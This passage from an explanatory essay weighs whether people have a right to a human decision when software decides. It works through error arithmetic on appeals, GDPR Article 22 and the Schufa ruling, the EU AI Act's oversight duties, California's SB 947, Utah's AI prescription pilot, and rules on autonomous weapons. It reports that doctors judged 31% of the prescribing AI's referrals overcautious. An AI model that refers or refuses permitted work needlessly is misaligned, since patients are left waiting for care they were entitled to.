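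Automation can also change how much power a government uses because, as Huq observes, it makes each use easier. If a fraud investigation takes an official two days, she has to choose whom to investigate, but software can send an accusing letter to everyone. A legislature can limit this by publishing the rules, setting the thresholds itself and keeping the power to switch the system off. These measures give the public control over the system as a whole without requiring a person to decide every case.

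### Choices that machines ought not to make

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that whether computers can do something is a separate question from whether people should let them. Even if a computer could produce a judge's or psychiatrist's decisions, he thought it wrong to give it tasks that call for wisdom, because it does not share the human experience from which such wisdom comes.

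Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that machines should make decisions because people make them badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that supporters of automation do not account for.

But human contact is not always kind. Huq describes officials who are in a hurry, may dislike the people they deal with, and have the power to make them reveal their failings to a stranger. He cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Someone applying for welfare may prefer an online form for the same reason. Weizenbaum could answer that feeling comfortable is different from being understood. But if a claimant knows this and still prefers the form, it is odd to insist on an interview for the sake of her dignity.

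Weizenbaum's objection is weak against software that finds tumours. It is much stronger when the decision is whether to condemn someone or end a patient's treatment, because many people think whoever makes such a decision should understand what it means. Even then, supporters of the objection have to say how many extra mistakes they would accept to keep a human decision-maker. If they would accept none, they agree with the argument from accuracy.

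### Loss of human skill

If a hospital lets software read every scan, its doctors may forget how to read them. Suppose the software errs in 3% of cases, practised doctors in 6% and unpractised doctors in 12%. If the software is out of service 5% of the time and unpractised doctors take over, the hospital's overall error rate is about 3.5%, still well below the practised doctors' 6%. Keeping doctors in practice and never using the software would produce fewer errors only if the software were out of service more than a third of the time.

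The greater danger is a fault that nobody notices because nobody can do the task any more. The hospital would also lose its human baseline, since almost any software would look good when tested against doctors who are out of practice. The hospital can reduce both risks by having some doctors read a random share of scans without the software. This would take extra time and might lead to a few more errors, but far less of both than leaving all the scans to doctors.

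Judges develop the law by deciding new kinds of cases and publishing their reasons. Huq notes that a machine may refine how it classifies cases without producing any rule that people can follow. A legal system could let software apply settled rules, but it would still need people or institutions to make new ones.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq considers many of these reasons and concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision. People already design and train every system, so he takes such a right to mean that a person must get involved after the machine has made a decision about someone. He then asks whether that would help, even in a case like Catherine Taylor's.

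His main worry is that human review adds errors. Until 2005, binding guidelines limited the sentences that American federal judges could give, much as a simple algorithm would. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. When probation officers overrode risk scores, their predictions became less accurate.

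Huq doubts that limiting appeals to people the machine refused would solve the problem. Both people like Taylor and people with false stories will appeal, and those with more money or knowledge may be more likely to appeal whether or not they are right.

Whether appeals help depends on the numbers. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 60 of the 100 people it wrongly refused and 180 of the 900 it rightly refused.

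| | Wrongly refused people who get their benefit | Others who get a benefit | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer | 45 | 18 | 73 |
| Careless reviewer | 30 | 36 | 106 |

The careless reviewer increases the number of errors, as Huq fears. The reviewer corrects 30 wrongful refusals but adds 36 wrongful payments. Leaving aside their cost, even these appeals are worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

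Huq's evidence also comes largely from sentencing and predictions of reoffending. Taylor needed someone to see that the software had flagged her in error. Documents could show that, so nobody had to predict her future better than the software did. Appeals can also expose a fault that affects many people, as the tribunal rulings against Robodebt did, although the government ignored them. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help find such faults but prefers regular tests of the whole system, though an agency can do both.

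Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. The system should have sound training data, meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

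Shany (2023) considers the proposed right by examining how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights through moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. The public's reluctance to let AI decide could provide some of that support. But these criteria describe how new rights have won acceptance, so meeting them would not answer Huq's question of whether this right deserves to be accepted.

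Huq makes a good case against a right to have a human make every decision. He does not show that people never need a right to a human decision, and the limits he himself places on machine learning leave decisions with an ethical element to people.

### What would count against a perfect machine

If a machine never misread a fact or misapplied a law, nobody would need an appeal to correct its mistakes, and no patient would suffer from its negligence. Its decisions would stay accurate even if officials forgot how to do its work. People would still want reasons, because a refused applicant needs to know what she could change, but a well-designed machine could provide those reasons.

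Sabera's objection would still apply. Even if the machine could predict with certainty that a man would commit a robbery next year, punishing him now would be punishing him for something he had not done. Weizenbaum's objection would also still apply, since it never depended on the machine making mistakes.

If a machine were always right, Danaher's concern might grow, because citizens would find it harder to justify overruling it. If the public could still change the machine's rules, it would keep some control, but only as long as it kept discussing what those rules should be. People disagree about some of these rules, such as who should get the last intensive-care bed, and in those cases no machine can be perfect by everyone's standard.

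### A sentencing machine that gives no reasons

A machine might sentence more consistently than any judge but give no reasons for its decisions. Its consistency would not establish the second premise, because its sentences could be consistently too harsh. A defendant could not tell whether his neighbourhood had led to a harsher sentence, and an appeal court would have no reasoning to examine. These are good grounds for refusing to use the machine, whether or not one accepts Weizenbaum's argument.

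Developers could make an AI judge cite the law and the facts behind each sentence it imposes. Such a system is plausible, since GPT-5 already followed the law more reliably than judges did in a simulated traffic case. People could still object that a person should be the one to condemn another, but a man could also object to getting seven years from one judge when another would have given him three.

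A court could partly meet both concerns by letting the machine set a maximum sentence, based on the offence and not on predicted risk. After hearing the defendant, a judge could give a shorter sentence, with written reasons, but never a longer one, so nobody would serve longer than if the machine decided alone. This fits negative retributivism, which forbids punishing offenders more than they deserve but does not require the full punishment they deserve. It would also bring back some inequality, since one man might serve two years and another four for the same crime. The court would have to check whether judges reserved leniency for people like themselves.

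### An emergency with no doctor

Suppose a sailor collapses far from port and the crew can't reach a doctor. Without treatment, 50 of 100 such patients would die. Following an AI system's instructions would save 40 of those 50, but the system's mistakes would kill five others. Fifteen patients would die instead of 50, so the crew should follow the system unless the patient is conscious and refuses.

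Most of the objections are weaker here. The system does not replace a doctor's judgement, because no doctor was available. Experts can examine the system's reasons afterwards, and the shipowner can accept liability before the voyage. Automated defibrillators already work similarly, analysing a patient's heart rhythm and withholding the shock if it would not help. But the owner should first compare the system with a printed emergency guide, which might save as many people and would work without electricity.

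The case is less clear if the shortage is permanent. A government that leaves a district without doctors for ten years has to compare the system with the doctors it could have hired, as well as with no care. The same problem arises in courts. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) calls access to justice around the world dire. A machine's ruling may be better than none, but that does not excuse a state from providing judges.

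### A benefit refusal that an official can reverse within a day

Suppose software wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 claims a year. Of those people, 240 reach an official who restores their benefit within a day, and 60 never challenge the refusal. Human officials would wrongly refuse only 200 people, but a successful appeal would take six weeks. If 150 people won such appeals, the other 50 would go without the benefit.

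| | Wrongly refused | Days spent waiting by those who win | Never get their benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with quick reversal | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Officials with slow appeals | 200 | 6,300 | 50 |

The officials are more accurate, but the software might do less harm, because someone can lose their home during a six-week wait. The second premise therefore has to cover what happens after an error as well as how often errors occur. A decision that is called reversible may also not be reversible for everyone. It was not for 60 people here, perhaps because they were too ill to respond or did not know that they could, as happened to some people under Robodebt.

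The office could telephone everyone who has not responded to a refusal. If the calls got half of those 60 people their benefit, the software would do better than the officials on both waiting time and lost benefits. Officials would have time to make the calls if the software saved roughly as much time as Nevada hoped. The office could also let the officials who reverse refusals so quickly hear appeals against their colleagues' decisions, which would remove much of the software's advantage.

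## Which decisions the law reserves for people

Laws differ over what makes a decision human. A bank officer, for example, might handle 400 loan applications a day. A credit agency sends a score for each applicant, the bank's software turns it into "grant" or "refuse", and the officer confirms the result in about five seconds without opening the file. She can overrule the software but never has. Whether a person has decided these applications, and whether that matters, depends on which law applies.

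### A right not to be subject to automated decisions

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way (set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 judgment *OQ v Land Hessen*). The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

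The right in Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A lender that qualifies for an exception can therefore let software refuse an applicant and involve an employee only if she complains.

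*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned the Schufa, the German credit agency in the survey by Rebitschek and colleagues. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. When she asked the Schufa what data it held about her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores. It kept the factors and their weights secret, adding that its customers made the decisions. The German court that heard her case saw a gap in this arrangement, because the Schufa didn't have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain how the score had been calculated.

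The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as the automated decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. By this reasoning, the agency's software made the decision about the officer's applicants before she saw it, and her five seconds make no difference. The decision may still be lawful if an exception applies. The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

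It is less clear how often an officer would have to disagree with the score before the bank no longer drew strongly on it. If she overruled one score in ten after reading the files, the bank could reasonably argue that she decides. The ruling also addressed a score from another company. If the bank produced its own, a court would have to ask whether the officer's involvement was genuine. European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that token involvement does not count, so the court would probably reach the same result.

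A second ruling, on the Austrian branch of the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet, concerns what the applicant can find out. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of which personal data the company used and how, and handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that one fewer missed payment would have got her the contract. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

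The bank officer could not explain why an application was refused, since she never learned why the software had marked it "refuse". The ruling can therefore help an applicant more than the officer's signature does, because it gives the applicant something to contest.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. Companies had asked for confirmation that they may automate a decision even when a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that governments appeared to have removed the change from their first compromise text. Governments were still negotiating in late May, when delegations received the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The old wording and the two rulings continue to apply unless the Council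 and the European Parliament adopt an amendment.

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, then relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to let software make significant decisions alone, provided they inform the people affected, let them respond and give them access to human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's test for this requires a reviewer to consider the relevant facts of each case, so the bank officer's involvement does not count as meaningful. But a British bank could remove her from the process and still comply, as long as refused applicants could have a person review their files.

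### Duties that depend on risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead sorts uses of AI by risk and puts duties on the companies that develop or use AI systems. Its high-risk list includes assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, triaging emergency patients and helping judges to interpret facts and law. A listed system may be exempt from the duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

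Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

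None of this generally requires a person to make the decision. A bank could meet Article 14 with software that decides alone while trained staff monitor it and can intervene. The relevant question is therefore whether the officer can oversee the system. If the bank gives her 400 files a day and doesn't tell her what the score leaves out, it has a weak claim that she can. If she has training, time and authority but accepts the system's results without checking them, the design may comply even though the oversight has failed. Knowing about automation bias might not help her, since warnings about AI errors reduced mistakes in some experiments but not in others.

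The bank does not have this duty yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Digital Policy Alert records that EU governments and the Parliament agreed in May to postpone them. The change took effect in July. The duties for lending, hiring, benefits and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

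Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. An officer's approval does not make such a prediction lawful, because "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on. The reason given in the Act's preamble, that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, is close to Sabera's objection to punishment based on prediction. Police may still use AI to help them assess a suspect's involvement in a crime if they already have objective, verifiable facts connected to that crime. Tools that predict reoffending partly from a person's record may fall on the high-risk list instead, so the ban is narrower than the usual label "predictive policing ban" suggests.

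### Fields in which AI may not decide alone

Some American states have rules for particular decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as work samples and witness interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

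If the bank officer approved dismissals instead of loans, the employer would break the law, because an officer who spends five seconds and doesn't open the file hasn't corroborated anything. The employer would also have trouble denying this. Once officials prove that an automated system was involved, the employer has to show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

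Even a diligent manager can miss errors under this law, because she may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for two hours, the manager will find two idle hours in the data and confirm the error. A rule that required evidence from another source, or a conversation with the worker, would catch more such mistakes. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute also does not define "primarily relies". Employers may therefore claim that their managers merely consulted a score.

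California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may make that judgement, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

Doctors at health insurers can be in a position much like the bank officer's. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through an automated process. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor who rejected a request for treatment at that speed could not have considered the patient's history. The Californian rule defines a human decision by what the person must examine, so it is harder to satisfy with just a signature. Insurers can still approve treatment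 automatically.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed duties across many fields to address discrimination by high-risk systems. The state repealed it before it took effect, after complaints from industry and the federal government, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026). The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The new law's duties apply when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

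Under that test, it does not matter whether the officer's approval counts as a human decision. The score clearly influenced it, so the duties apply unless the bank is exempt. The law does not prohibit the software from deciding alone, but it lets refused applicants correct inaccurate information about themselves and, in some cases, obtain human review.

### Permission to decide alone

Utah has moved in the opposite direction by letting an AI system renew prescriptions. The pilot, run with the start-up Doctronic, began around the start of 2026. Patients choose a drug they already take and answer questions about their health. The AI sends the prescription to a pharmacy if it finds the renewal appropriate and refers uncertain cases to a doctor. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs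 for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handles that class alone.

State and federal laws do not normally allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those restrictions, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports. By contrast, California's Assembly Bill 1979, signed into law in September, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

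TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed every recommendation. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

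Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals, and a doctor would want to know more about roughly 65 of them. Without the doctor, those 65 patients would get their drugs anyway. Most might come to no harm, since a doctor who wants a test result hasn't necessarily found a mistake. But the doctors judged the renewals from information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a symptom it never asked about. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash.

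The 250 checks could miss rare dangers. Even if doctors found nothing wrong in any of them, up to about 1.2% of renewals in that class could still be unsafe. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. Officials replied that the AI may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. They also argue that the pilot eases a shortage of clinicians, especially in rural areas.

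One advantage of Utah's approach over many rules that require a reviewer is that it measures how often doctors disagree with the AI before removing them from the process. The bank officer could approve scores for years without anyone testing whether she would notice a bad one. To make use of the measurement, Utah would have to decide in advance what rate of disagreement should keep the doctors in place.

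Other laws permit automation only for certain types of decision or if it meets a required standard. Since 2017, German authorities have been able to fully automate administrative decisions only where a law allows it and an official would have had no discretion or room for judgement. They can automate a fixed fee, but not a decision about hardship. That rule alone would not have prevented a scheme like Robodebt, because applying a bad formula requires no discretion.

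The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a target for self-driving vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than the average driver. It makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

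### Weapons and nuclear launch

The law is much less specific about the decision to kill. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets after a person activates it, so the operator may not know exactly what it will strike or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law already applies to such weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, but no treaty specifically requires a person to approve each attack.

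Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers. At a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

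About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. A UN General Assembly committee needs only a majority, and 163 states had voted there the month before to support a call for negotiations. A treaty negotiated outside the convention could come sooner, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to join.

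A soldier might take five seconds to confirm each target the software proposes, as the bank officer does with loans. If an autonomous weapon is defined as one that attacks without human intervention, her confirmation means this weapon doesn't qualify. Campaigners such as the coalition Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and a soldier with no time to check for civilians has little such control. The wording the experts choose will therefore matter almost as much as whether the instrument is binding.

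Several governments have promised to keep people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements that a later government could withdraw, and outsiders can hardly verify whether governments are keeping to them.

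The American wording covers both the launch order and the information that reaches the president. If it covered only the order, a president with ten minutes to respond to a software-generated warning might still depend on that warning as much as the bank officer depends on her score.

### Are the rules too weak or too strict?

Critics who find the rules too weak point to enforcement. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that Colorado's law exempts many of the organisations likely to use automated decisions and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so people cannot themselves sue for violations. California's legislators also dropped a provision that would have let workers sue under SB 947, which sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If corroborating a dismissal properly takes a manager half an hour and costs $25, an employer that skips it saves money on average whenever the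 chance of paying the penalty is below 5%. Punitive damages and legal fees could change that calculation, but only if officials bring a case.

This criticism is strong because the people affected usually cannot see how an organisation decided. A refused borrower does not know that the officer spent five seconds on her file. Rights to an explanation help, and regulators could also require banks to record how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software. Neither figure proves that a review was careless, since good software gives a reviewer little to correct, but regulators could use the two together to decide where to test reviewers with cases that contain known errors.

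The opposite complaint is that such rules stop organisations from making better decisions. Newsom vetoed a broader version of the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025, citing its "overly broad restrictions" and its notice requirements even for innocuous tools. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom feared limits on the use of customer ratings could keep employers from rewarding good workers. The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. In Colorado, technology companies warned that the 2024 law would make firms avoid the state, though a company's warning about a law it opposes is weak evidence of what it would do.

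Review costs money. If the bank officer spent ten minutes on each of her 400 daily applications, the work would take about 67 hours a day, and the bank would need more than eight full-time officers to do it. The bank would pass on some of that cost to borrowers. If its software is more accurate than its staff, the extra reviews could also make the decisions worse.

Most of the rules reduce this workload because they do not require a person to handle every case. The GDPR's exceptions let lenders automate first decisions, and California's insurance rule applies only when an insurer would limit or delay care. If the bank reviewed only refusals, as under the insurance rule, and 80 of the 400 applications were marked "refuse", reviewing them carefully would take about 13 hours, less than a working day for two officers. A wrong approval could still leave a borrower with a debt she can't repay,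 so the bank would also have to check a sample of approvals.

Whether a person should review approvals or refusals depends on who is harmed when the decision is wrong. An insurer that wrongly approves a scan mostly loses money, but in Utah a wrong approval can give a patient a dangerous drug, so a rule that reserved only refusals for doctors would not protect that patient. The objection that human review blocks better decisions is most convincing against a law that requires review in every case, regardless of the evidence, and weak against one that requires a person only for the answer that could do harm.
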